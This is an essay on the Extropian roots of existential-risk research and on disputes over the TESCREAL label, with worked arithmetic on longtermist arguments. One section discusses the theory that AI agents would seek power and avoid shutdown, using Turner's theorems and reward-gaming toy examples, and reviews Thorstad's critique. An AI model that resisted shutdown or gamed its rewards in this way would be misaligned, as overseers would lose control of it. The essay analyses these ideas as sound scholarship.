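Critics are right to see a resemblance between the Extropians and existential-risk researchers. But the broader a shared theme is, the less it shows about inheritance, because many people who never met a transhumanist also trust experts or dislike nationalism. To show that a specific assumption was inherited, a historian needs to find a specific source for it. For example, a researcher who wants governments to restrict the training of large AI models cannot have got that idea from More, but might have got it from Bostrom or from the treaties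 on nuclear weapons.

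## Which of the founders' assumptions does present work still need?

Researchers can inherit an assumption from the extropians without needing it. The test is to remove the assumption from a current argument and see whether the conclusion still follows. Suppose a council wants a sea wall because storms are getting worse and because it expects the town to grow tenfold. If the wall is worth its cost for current residents alone, critics can reject the growth forecast without weakening the case for the wall. If the wall is worth its cost only once the town has grown, the case depends on the forecast, and people should be debating that.

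The answer depends on which conclusion one tests. Showing that governments should spend more on preventing deadly pandemics requires much weaker assumptions than showing that preventing extinction matters more than anything else. The test also applies to arguments rather than to the people who make them, since someone who hopes for a galaxy full of posthumans can still argue for pandemic monitoring on grounds that anyone would accept.

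Four of the founders' assumptions are worth testing this way: that failing to reach advanced technology would itself be a catastrophe, that vast future populations account for most of what matters morally, that digital minds count as people, and that superhuman AI is coming.

### Would it be a catastrophe to stop here?

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted these risks into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity. A "shriek" is a posthuman world that achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable. A "whimper" is a posthuman civilisation that gradually loses nearly everything we value.

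Three of these four definitions refer to posthumanity. If people lived well for as long as the Earth lasted, but only as ordinary humans, Bostrom would have called that a crunch. He even considered whether reaching posthumanity late might count as a disaster. If a desirable future has to include the people alive now, he wrote, then a smooth transition eighty years from now would come too late for nearly all of them, but he didn't settle whether it has to include them.

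*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) revised the definition to cover "premature" extinction and the destruction of humanity's potential for "desirable future development". It also replaced posthumanity with "technological maturity", meaning economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest level achievable. A mature civilisation could presumably settle space, redesign human bodies and build superintelligent minds. If humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, Bostrom calls the outcome "permanent stagnation" and counts it as an existential catastrophe. The assumption is also present, less visibly, in his account of extinction, where "premature" means before technological maturity.

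This standard is demanding. Suppose a billion people live comfortably on Earth, with today's technology, for the next billion years. That makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each, which most people would call a magnificent success. But Bostrom estimates that a mature civilisation of digital minds could support at least 10^52 lives, which is 10^36 times as many. If value simply adds up, settling for the comfortable billion years would be almost as great a loss as extinction tomorrow.

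Some longtermists find such a result hard to believe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research group Forethought, imagines a free and peaceful society of a hundred billion very happy people. Its authors' common-sense intuition is that no future could be good enough to justify trading a guarantee of this society for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of extinction.

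Ord relies less on the assumption in *The precipice* (2020). He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which can take three forms: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which nobody recovers, and a permanent dystopia "with little or no value". He doesn't mention technological maturity in that list, and a billion comfortable years without it wouldn't be a dystopia. But readers still have to decide what humanity's potential is. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* takes it to mean posthumans colonising the universe and running simulations full of happy digital people. Ord leaves room for that reading, since he says he doesn't mean to exclude successors to *Homo sapiens* (quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*). Yet someone who thinks our potential consists of good human lives on Earth can use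 Ord's definition unchanged, whereas they would have to drop one of Bostrom's four classes from 2013.

Other definitions drop the assumption. An American law of 2022, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. A Cambridge review from 2025, *Extinction of the human species*, quotes Bostrom's 2013 definition but covers only extinction. Bostrom himself used a threshold of mass death in 2019, when he wrote about technologies that could devastate civilisation. According to *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, he meant anything at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's people (1.2 billion today) or more than halving the world's economic output for over a decade. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models sets a far lower threshold for "catastrophic risk", at more than 50 deaths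 or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

| Definition | Is a comfortable but permanent halt in technology a catastrophe? |
|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Yes, a crunch |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Yes, permanent stagnation |
| Ord, 2020 | Depends on what humanity's potential is |
| American law, 2022 | No |
| Cambridge review, 2025 | No |
| California law, 2025 | No |

Defining the term by extinction alone causes a different problem. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will inevitably die out some day, so a catastrophe would be certain whatever anyone did. Adding a date, such as the end of this century, fixes this without mentioning technology. The narrow definition also leaves out permanent global tyranny, which people with no interest in posthumans may fear as much as extinction.

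This assumption is therefore optional. Some of the people who probably still hold it don't use it in their best-known argument. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration against building superintelligence, though Bostrom has observed that they seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay. A commenter on the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quotes a description of their plan, in which people would first enhance their own intelligence, perhaps by uploading their minds, and these smarter "(trans)humans" would then work out how to make AI safe. That plan is transhumanist, but if superintelligence built now would kill everyone, that is reason enough for the treaty, whether or not people ever enhance themselves.

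### How much depends on future people?

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) made the best-known argument from vast future populations. He observed that stars are giving off energy that nobody uses, and tried to estimate how many lives it could support.

Bostrom put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, at about 10^13. A computer built around one star might perform 10^42 operations a second, while a human brain performs perhaps 10^17. Each star could therefore run 10^25 minds, and the whole supercluster 10^38. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10^38 lives, which he rounds to 10^29 a second.

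He made a second estimate for readers who doubt that minds can run on computers. With 10 billion biological people around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people, and the loss would be over 10 trillion lives a second. Dividing 10^23 by the roughly 3 billion seconds in a century gives about 30 trillion, so the often-quoted figure of 100 trillion is about three times too high.

Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four", even though the argument seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a ten-year delay wastes a tiny fraction of that time, whereas extinction wastes all of it. If there are a billion years to use, raising the chance of using them by one percentage point would justify a delay of 10 million years, a hundredth of the total.

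Later writers have mostly kept the part about extinction. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, they usually use the term to mean the loss from never expanding into space, rather than from expanding late.

Bostrom's 2013 paper includes a version of the argument that needs neither space travel nor digital minds. It starts from the 10^16 lives possible on Earth alone. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 10^8, would save an expected 100 million lives (the number at stake multiplied by the change in probability). He also gave the estimate of 10^52 lives only a 1% chance of being right, and wrote that cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would then be worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is 10^20. His figures give 10^30, so he understated the result ten-billionfold. Hardly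 anyone would notice the error, because numbers of this size are so remote from experience.

If we count only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a thousand still saves 8 million expected lives, about the population of New York City. This calculation requires no assumptions about posthumans or even grandchildren.

| Cut in the risk of extinction | Expected lives saved among 8 billion living people | Expected lives saved among 10^16 future people |
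|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 10 trillion |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 10 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10^15 | 0.000008 | 10 |

In the last row, the cut saves almost nobody now living, but it saves 10 expected lives if future people count. Anyone who rejects the assumption that future people count therefore has no reason to pay for such a cut.

Many real decisions fall between these extremes. GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on mosquito nets could save a life. At that price, someone who cares only about living people should prefer a one-in-a-thousand cut in extinction risk to nets if the cut costs less than $40 billion. For a cut of one in a billion, the limit is $40,000. A researcher who costs $100,000 a year and reduces the risk by one in a billion is therefore a worse buy than nets, but a far better one if future people count. Nobody can measure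 such a small change in risk, so the example only illustrates where the assumption matters. A donor choosing between two small grants often needs it, though a government with a large programme may not.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the case for preventing catastrophes "does not depend on longtermism". They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already shows that governments should spend much more. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. By this standard, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $3.4 trillion, counting only the roughly 340 million Americans. Shulman and Thornley add that the longtermist argument goes too far, because it would also require governments to impose extreme sacrifices on people alive now for small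 reductions in risk. They think a democratic government can't base its policy on that argument.

If future people aren't counted, though, the case for reducing the risk depends much more on how large it is. If the total risk of extinction this century were one in a million, nobody could subtract one in a thousand from it. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that people who had examined the question typically put the total existential risk this century at 10–20%, a figure that also covers disasters short of extinction. He admitted that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement. Unlike an official who counts only living citizens, a longtermist can still think the risk worth reducing even if the estimate is a million times too high.

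People can also object to extinction without adding up lives. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which we owe some loyalty. Bostrom also mentions a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. These views give people a reason to prevent extinction, but they don't determine how much of a health budget should go toward preventing it.

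### If value does not simply add up

Bostrom assumes in his calculations that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. Some philosophers think the average quality of life matters instead. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) asked whether arguments like Bostrom's still hold if those philosophers are right.

Suppose 10 billion people each have a welfare of 1. We can either raise everyone to 2 or create a trillion extra people with a welfare of 1.5. Creating the extra people gives a far higher total, but the average is then about 1.5 instead of 2, so someone who cares about the average should help the people who already exist.

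Tarsney and Thomas noticed that this changes if the average must also include everyone whom the choice doesn't affect. If we add a million billion animals with a welfare of 0, raising the living people to 2 brings the overall average to 0.00002, while creating the trillion extra people brings it to about 0.0015. On this measure, the second option is much better. So people who reject simple addition may still have to give enormous weight to the future, provided that they count animals, past people or distant aliens. But if those others had an average welfare above 1.5, creating the extra people would lower the average.

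Longtermists have therefore found ways to keep the vast future without Bostrom's utilitarianism. Some of them have also stopped accepting what he inferred from it. In 2013 he appealed to the size of the future to defend Maxipok, a rule of thumb from his 2002 paper, which tells people acting for humanity as a whole to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects the rule while holding on to the importance of the far future. It splits the value of an action into two parts:

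Change in expected value = (change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe × value of the future) + (new chance of avoiding catastrophe × change in that value)

Suppose a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would also make civilisation 5% worse for ever. The 5% loss outweighs the 1% gain, but under Maxipok we should still choose the world government. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the article, replied that most ways of locking in a bad future would leave it less than a tenth as good as it could have been, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes. That may answer the objection in severe cases, but it doesn't help with a loss of 5%.

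### When counting only the living favours haste

Setting aside the far future could make the field's conclusions more moderate, as critics might expect, but that depends on which of the founders' other hopes remain.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who already exist. He sets digital minds aside, along with aliens and other considerations he calls "arcane". The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and could expect to live another 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy when

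(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

Bostrom's argument depends almost entirely on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 33%, and if it added none, to zero. So Bostrom has left out future generations and kept a hope that Max More had in the 1990s, and together these choices turn an argument for extreme caution into one for considerable haste. His more complicated models allow time for safety research, but most recommend waiting less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow.

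This also complicates the figure of 8 million lives, which is correct only if reducing the risk causes no deaths elsewhere. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay has to reduce the risk of extinction by almost 0.8 percentage points to save as many living people as would die because of it. People can ignore most of this loss if they doubt that superintelligence would end death, and will find it trivial if they count 10^16 future people.

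In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a mathematician who fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65, calls *Optimal timing for superintelligence* an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct, or endorse it all things considered, but he thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view.

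### Do digital minds have to count?

Without digital minds, Bostrom's 2013 estimate of future lives falls from 10^52 to about 10^32. That is still more than 10^22 times the number of people alive today, so anyone who adds up lives will reach the same conclusion about extinction.

Digital minds matter more in deciding what counts as extinction. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, whatever it is made of. He might not have to call it a catastrophe if conscious, happy machines replaced us, but he would if the machines felt nothing, because nobody would enjoy the wealth they produced.

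Someone who denies that machines can ever be conscious has more reason to fear being replaced by them. People who, like Hans Moravec, would accept machines as our descendants have some consolation. Critics sometimes treat the belief in digital minds as part of what makes researchers afraid of AI, but this fear is more reasonable without that belief.

Arguments against extinction therefore don't need the belief, although research on digital minds continues. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists which legal rights digital beings should have among the decisions that could soon become permanent, and whoever makes that decision will need a view on whether such beings count morally.

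### Is superhuman AI still an assumption?

If superhuman AI were impossible, governments would still have reason to prevent nuclear war and engineered pandemics. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, would lose its main argument. MIRI (2024) wants major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide because it believes that AI smarter than humans would otherwise destroy humanity.

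A weaker claim is enough for many purposes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that superhuman AI arrives this century and a 5% chance that it then kills everyone. The combined risk is 0.5%, or 40 million expected deaths among people alive now. Both percentages are invented, but a government that accepted similar figures would have good reason to act without being sure that superhuman AI was coming.

People also have different grounds for expecting advanced AI now. In the 1990s, extropians relied largely on forecasts of computing power and on arguments about machines that improve themselves. MacAskill told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that progress in AI had changed his mind about timing, and that he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He had already encountered the question at seminars for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013,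 but anyone can examine the progress he cites, including people who reject the book's arguments.

Nearly all work on existential risk from AI still needs some version of this assumption. It isn't enough to establish the risk on its own, because a superhuman machine might be harmless.

### An old argument judged on its merits

Researchers often appeal to instrumental convergence to show that such a machine would be dangerous. This is the argument that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power, because power will probably help an agent get whatever it wants. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early version of the argument in 2008, and Bostrom gave a standard statement of it in 2012.

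Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises the argument without relying on its history. He separates three claims that its defenders often run together:

- **Goal realisation:** power would improve an agent's chances of achieving many different goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

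A prediction of catastrophe requires the last claim, but many defenders argue mainly for the first. Thorstad admits that money would help him achieve many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

Defenders reply that an AI might not have such scruples, because training can produce goals that nobody intended. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, and when there were plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts these examples but points out that the systems were very simple. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and to say whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up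 the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This is weak evidence, because a system can describe the right thing to do and then do something else. METR's reports on what AI agents did in tests are more relevant than what a chatbot says it would do. But Thorstad is right that the bucket example is far from showing that humans would lose control, and that defenders have to supply the missing steps.

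In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to do so with mathematics, proving theorems about agents that move between states and collect rewards. In a much simplified case, a robot can either shut itself down or enter a room and settle in one of two corners. These three resting places get rewards of 3, 2 and 1 at random, and a patient robot will go wherever the 3 is. The 3 is on shutdown in two of the six possible assignments and in the room in the other four. So the robot avoids shutdown on most assignments, because staying on gives it more options.

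Thorstad answers by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the robot counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has ten resting places, the highest reward will be there in ten cases out of twelve. By the same reasoning, most robots would go to Dreamland, so we could solve the problem by building it. A defender may object that a clever robot would see Dreamland as just a more elaborate shutdown. But then we can infer little about what a clever robot will do from the number of states, and the original argument relied on counting them.

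Thorstad also doubts that rearranging an agent's rewards tells us much about real agents. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal. That doesn't make him lucky not to be one, because his values weren't drawn at random. An AI's values wouldn't be either, since developers train it on particular data for particular purposes.

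Turner's defenders could reply that nobody knows which values training will produce, and that counting possibilities is a reasonable way to express this ignorance. They would still have to explain why we should count one shutdown state instead of ten dreams. Thorstad doesn't show that training will produce decent values. He is confident that a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect moral learning to see that disempowering humanity is wrong, but an agent can see that an act is wrong and still do it.

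His criticism therefore shows that one can't predict disaster merely from the fact that machines will have goals, though it doesn't prove that AI is safe. Defenders need to make specific claims about how developers build and train these systems, and experiments can test many of those claims. Every step of the criticism would be equally good or bad if Max More had invented instrumental convergence.

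### Which assumptions remain

The four assumptions play different roles in different arguments, so it makes little sense to ask whether the field as a whole still depends on them.

| Conclusion | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Governments should spend more on preventing extinction | None of the four, if they can reduce the risk noticeably |
| Even a minuscule cut in extinction risk is worth a great deal | Vast future populations count |
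| A comfortable but permanent halt in technology is nearly as bad as extinction | Advanced technology would add enormously to the value of the future |
| Governments should stop the development of the most advanced AI | A serious chance that superhuman AI is coming, and a reason to think it dangerous |
| Companies should launch superintelligence soon, even at high risk | Superhuman AI is coming and would greatly extend the lives of people alive now |

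Researchers still expect superhuman AI, with much better evidence than the founders had. Some, mainly longtermists, also still believe that vast future populations account for most of the moral value at stake. Most arguments for preventing extinction don't depend on the other two assumptions, though some researchers still hold them.

Most current work has dropped other early views. In 2002 Bostrom tentatively ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely cause of sudden extinction, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in, and badly programmed superintelligence. Many longtermists, including Ord, now put AI first. Attitudes to stopping technology have changed too. According to a summary of an interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence,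 an idea that would have dismayed Max More, who wrote the Extropian Principles. These changes in what people fear and what they ask governments to do count against Gleiberman's claim that the agenda never changed.

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the ethics of extinction from the study of how it might happen. For much of the field this would be fairly easy. A biologist can estimate whether a virus could kill everyone without deciding whether humanity should settle the galaxy. The separation would be harder for someone choosing between funding the biologist and buying mosquito nets, who has to decide whose lives to count.

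## Why do heirs of the same mailing lists disagree?

People can inherit the same assumption and still want opposite policies. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that governments should stop the training of large AI systems worldwide, and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban. That October the investor Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which claims that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that preventing AI that would have saved lives is "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) called this a straw man and asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in medicine. Yudkowsky came close, since he had considered exempting systems trained only on biology but said he would drop the exemption if it complicated the ban.

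Yet both men think AI will change the world more than almost anything else, and both hope that intelligent beings descended from us will spread across the stars. Anyone who infers people's commitments from their extropian background has to explain how such similar hopes led them to favor such different policies.

### Who counts as an heir?

Yudkowsky's own posts document his connection to the extropians. Andreessen's connection is much weaker. For a while his Twitter profile included the word "TESCREAList", but he had taken the word from his critics and later removed it.

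The manifesto is better evidence. It ends with a list of more than fifty "patron saints", including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the economists Julian Simon and Friedrich Hayek, but not Max More. More had put Simon on the extropians' reading list and drew heavily on Hayek for his principle of Spontaneous Order, so he and Andreessen could have reached the same optimism about markets by reading the same economists.

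One phrase in the manifesto does point towards the extropians. Genetic Literacy Project quotes a passage in which Andreessen promises to fulfil "the Law of Accelerating Returns", Kurzweil's name for his claim that technology improves at an ever faster rate. Kurzweil moved in extropian circles. The phrase is good evidence that Andreessen took something from Kurzweil, but it doesn't show that he took anything from the mailing list.

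People who did argue on the list have also ended up on different sides. In 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated the future of AI on the blog they shared. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it could overpower everyone else. Hanson expected many competing firms to make gradual improvements, with no project getting very far ahead. In 2023 Max More, the founder of extropianism, published an essay against "AI doomerism". He and Yudkowsky, the movement's best-known alumnus, disagree about whether to keep building more powerful AI, though both took part in the discussions of the 1990s.

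### The same hopes with different odds

Two people can favor opposite policies because they disagree about one number. Suppose they agree that a successful superintelligence would be worth 100 points and extinction would be worth nothing. They can build it now or wait ten years for safety research. They also agree that waiting would halve the risk of extinction but would mean losing lives and discoveries worth one point.

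If one of them puts the risk at 20%, she expects 80 points from building now (0.8 × 100) and about 89 from waiting (0.9 × 99), so she waits. If the other puts it at 1%, he expects 99 points from building now and about 98.5 from waiting (0.995 × 99), so he builds. Waiting is the better choice when the risk is above about 2%. These figures are invented, but Truthdig describes a similar disagreement, in which Andreessen thinks the chance of doom is very low and Yudkowsky expects an AGI built under anything like current conditions to kill everyone.

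The sociologist James Hughes wants governments to regulate AI and spread its benefits, and different odds don't explain his position. He was never much of an extropian. In *EcoSocialism and the Technoprogressive Perspective*, Hughes (2021) recalls that when he discovered the transhumanists in the 1990s, he liked their enthusiasm for technology but disliked their neglect of social justice. He had already started a small journal called *EcoSocialist Review*. He responded with a social democratic version of transhumanism, which he set out in his book *Citizen Cyborg*.

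He still holds this position. In Technoprogressive Hub's *Left Transhumanism*, an interview with a fellow socialist, Hughes says he worries about the risks of AI and wants it regulated, but is uneasy about left-wing campaigns that oppose data centres altogether. IEET (2026), a newsletter from his institute, lists policies that he and a colleague had discussed as "technoprogressive", such as a universal basic income, progressive taxes and sovereign wealth funds. Few of these policies would have appealed to More, who wanted markets to replace most of government.

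Anders Sandberg, a regular on the extropians list, offered an explanation for such differences in 1994. He wrote that transhumanism has no fixed place in politics and that people attach it to whatever political views they already hold. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002) opens with this remark, which fits Hughes himself very well. It doesn't fit Yudkowsky, who has described himself as a small-"l" libertarian. Few people would have predicted from this that he would call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, enforced by air strikes. He reached that position through his estimate of the danger, after years of wanting to build such an AI himself.

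*Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* describes what some futurists call "up wing" thought, the belief that technology can move humanity beyond the dispute between left and right. It gives a reason to doubt that such ideas are as politically neutral as Sandberg suggests. People who expect a machine to settle political disputes have less reason to take part in them, which helps the machine's owners even if nobody intended it.

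### Digital money

Several people whose work led up to Bitcoin also took part in the extropians' discussions. Hal Finney, the cryptographer who later suggested the "genetic heuristic", wrote about electronic cash in issue 10 of *Extropy* in 1993. In January 2009 he received the first bitcoins sent from one person to another. Nick Szabo, another list member, described "smart contracts", agreements that a computer program carries out, in issue 16 in 1996. Wei Dai, who posted to the list from 1997, proposed a currency called b-money in 1998, and the 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin cites it.

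Their writings are political as well as technical. Dai opened his b-money proposal by saying he was fascinated by crypto-anarchy, in which government is "permanently forbidden and permanently unnecessary". But he announced it on the cypherpunks list, a separate forum for people who wanted to use cryptography to protect privacy from governments and companies. Finney and Szabo belonged to that circle too. The anti-government ideas behind Bitcoin could therefore have reached its designer, the still-unidentified Satoshi Nakamoto, through the cypherpunks rather than the Extropians.

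David Golumbia, a scholar of digital culture, made the best-known argument that Bitcoin carries its founders' politics. In *The Politics of Bitcoin: Software as Right-Wing Extremism* (2016), he traced much of what enthusiasts said about money to the American far right, including the beliefs that central banks are a conspiracy against the public and that inflation is theft. He thought people who would never have joined a far-right group picked up these beliefs along with the technology. He accepted that not everyone involved was on the right, but doubted that the others could resist the political values built into the software.

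This is partly true. Nakamoto limited the supply to 21 million bitcoins, so no central bank can issue more in a recession. Someone who distrusts central banks will like that rule, but it applies to everyone who uses Bitcoin.

But today's Bitcoin users need to believe very little. A migrant worker who sends bitcoins home must believe that her family can exchange them for cash, and an investor must expect someone to pay more for them later. Neither needs a theory of the state. Governments have also adopted the currency, which an anarchist could hardly have wanted. El Salvador made Bitcoin legal tender in 2021, and in March 2025 the American president ordered the creation of a national bitcoin reserve.

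The founders' politics didn't determine the design either. Dai and Nakamoto both wanted money without a central bank, but they disagreed about how to control its supply. Dai had planned to tie b-money's value to a basket of ordinary goods, which would have kept prices steadier. He later wrote on LessWrong that Bitcoin's monetary policy had failed because the price swings so much.

Bitcoin is a useful extreme case because its software constrains its users. A user who dislikes the limit of 21 million coins must persuade most of the network to change the software, or leave, whereas a researcher who dislikes Bostrom's definition of existential risk can write a different one, as several have. If Bitcoin users needn't share the founders' outlook, researchers have even less reason to.

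Some of the money has also gone to a campaign to slow AI down, which Andreessen opposes. Szabo described smart contracts in *Extropy*, and programmers now run them on Ethereum. The idea thus helped to make a fortune for Vitalik Buterin, who helped to found the network. As Truthdig notes, Buterin provided much of the funding for the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

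### Torres's shared backdrop

In the Truthdig essay, Émile Torres places "doomers" such as Yudkowsky and "accelerationists" such as Andreessen at opposite ends of one community, with the Future of Life Institute somewhere in the middle. Torres says they all hope for abundance, immortality and a posthuman civilisation among the stars, and regard superintelligence as the most direct way to get there. In Torres's account, they came to disagree when AGI seemed to be getting closer and some of them began to fear that the plan would backfire.

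Torres (2026), in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, imagines the dispute as a party in Silicon Valley. The guests are lightly disguised versions of 17 real people, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Toby Ord, Elon Musk and the heads of several AI companies. They argue about whether digital minds should replace us and whether such minds need to share our values. The next day, a visitor who was at the party realises that all of the guests want someone to build superintelligence eventually and want conscious posthumans to colonise the universe.

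Torres's main example compares Yudkowsky with Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who promotes developing AI as fast as possible under the name Beff Jezos. Verdon doesn't mind if conscious machines replace humanity, while Yudkowsky wants machines that share human values and let people like him survive. But Torres quotes Yudkowsky saying on a podcast that he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable one, to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun. Torres sees one significant difference between the two men and attributes their hostility to the "narcissism of small differences", the tendency of similar people to quarrel over minor disagreements.

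Clarke's *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic* quotes Andreessen and Verdon attacking a residency for people who want to make videos about the dangers of AI. Andreessen called the movement behind it a "lifestyle grift", and Verdon called the effort evil.

The podcast remark is good evidence that Yudkowsky and Verdon share a hope, since most people wouldn't accept that trade on any terms. But the difference between them determines whether governments should close the leading AI laboratories and, if Yudkowsky is right, whether everyone now alive will be killed.

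Torres also asks readers to picture a map of ideologies on a wall. Up close, the seven movements occupy distinct places, but from across the room they merge into one spot, with Torres and Gebru more than five feet away from it. That is fair if the map shows what people hope for in the distant future, but a map of what they want governments to do about AI would look very different. As Brennan points out, Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

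| Person | Connection to the extropians | What they want for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | On the list by 1996 | Halt development |
| More | Founded the movement | Continue development |
| Hughes | Helped to run a rival transhumanist group | Regulate it and share the benefits |
| Andreessen | Indirect, through Kurzweil | Speed it up |
| Torres | Critic of the movement | A moratorium, perhaps permanent |

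On this second map, Torres stands next to Yudkowsky, and More stands next to Andreessen.

Torres has narrowed the definition of a "TESCREAList". In 2023 it covered anyone linked to more than one of the seven movements, but in 2026 Torres counts only people who think we ought to create posthumans. This is better because it classifies people by what they believe instead of whom they know. But it also makes Torres's claim that all TESCREALists share roughly the same vision of the future true largely by definition. We still have to establish separately whether a particular researcher shares that vision, and we can't tell from their intellectual ancestry.

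Torres says that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. One reader replied that fewer than a fifth of tech-company employees probably are. Neither cited a survey, and a survey of Silicon Valley would be weak evidence about a biologist in Cambridge who studies pandemics.

### Brennan's comparison with liberal democracy

Ozy Brennan also thinks there is a shared backdrop, but sees it as a feature of the debate rather than a creed that every participant holds. Brennan makes this point by comparing Yudkowsky and Andreessen to Democrats and Republicans, whose quarrels make no sense to an outsider until someone explains what both parties take for granted. Brennan thinks the TESCREAL label can provide that explanation for people who come across an argument about AI. They may need it even more than newcomers to party politics do, because schools teach liberal democracy but not the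 premises of Silicon Valley.

Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of the people having it. Someone who finds transhumanism absurd can argue for safer AI, just as a monarchist can vote. Many people who build AI have never heard of any of the seven movements.

Even people inside the movements don't accept every conclusion. They call it "getting off the crazy train" when someone follows an argument until its conclusions become too strange and then stops. Some worry about AI but reject the view that a larger population of less happy people could be better than a smaller, happier one. Others work to prevent engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets. Brennan admits that nobody has a principled rule for where to stop, and that people become uncomfortable when asked about it. If members stop at different points, a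 critic can't infer one of their beliefs from another, let alone from a mailing list they never read.

The comparison also helps Torres, though. Someone who rejected elections altogether would think that what Democrats and Republicans share matters more than anything they disagree about. Likewise, if you doubt that a computer could ever have a mind, or think humanity should not colonise other galaxies, you may think Yudkowsky and Andreessen are making versions of the same mistake. Brennan partly concedes this by writing that Torres's dispute with these movements is entirely about what utopia ought to look like. Someone in that dispute is right to target the shared premises, but those premises are much less useful to an official deciding whether to license large AI models, because people who accept them give opposite advice.

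### The progressive wing

Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh attacked the acronym in their 2023 essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They shared some of the critics' objections to Silicon Valley's elites, but argued that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing, which the critics had ignored. They also feared that wholesale condemnation would discourage people on the left from thinking about the future. They later made the same case on the podcast Bungacast.

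Torres replies that the essay relied on a handful of social media posts because it came out before Torres and Gebru had published anything on the subject. Torres also denies that the acronym describes a conspiracy. This second reply is sound, since claiming that a set of ideologies influenced an industry doesn't imply that anyone plotted in secret. But neither reply addresses the point about the progressive wing.

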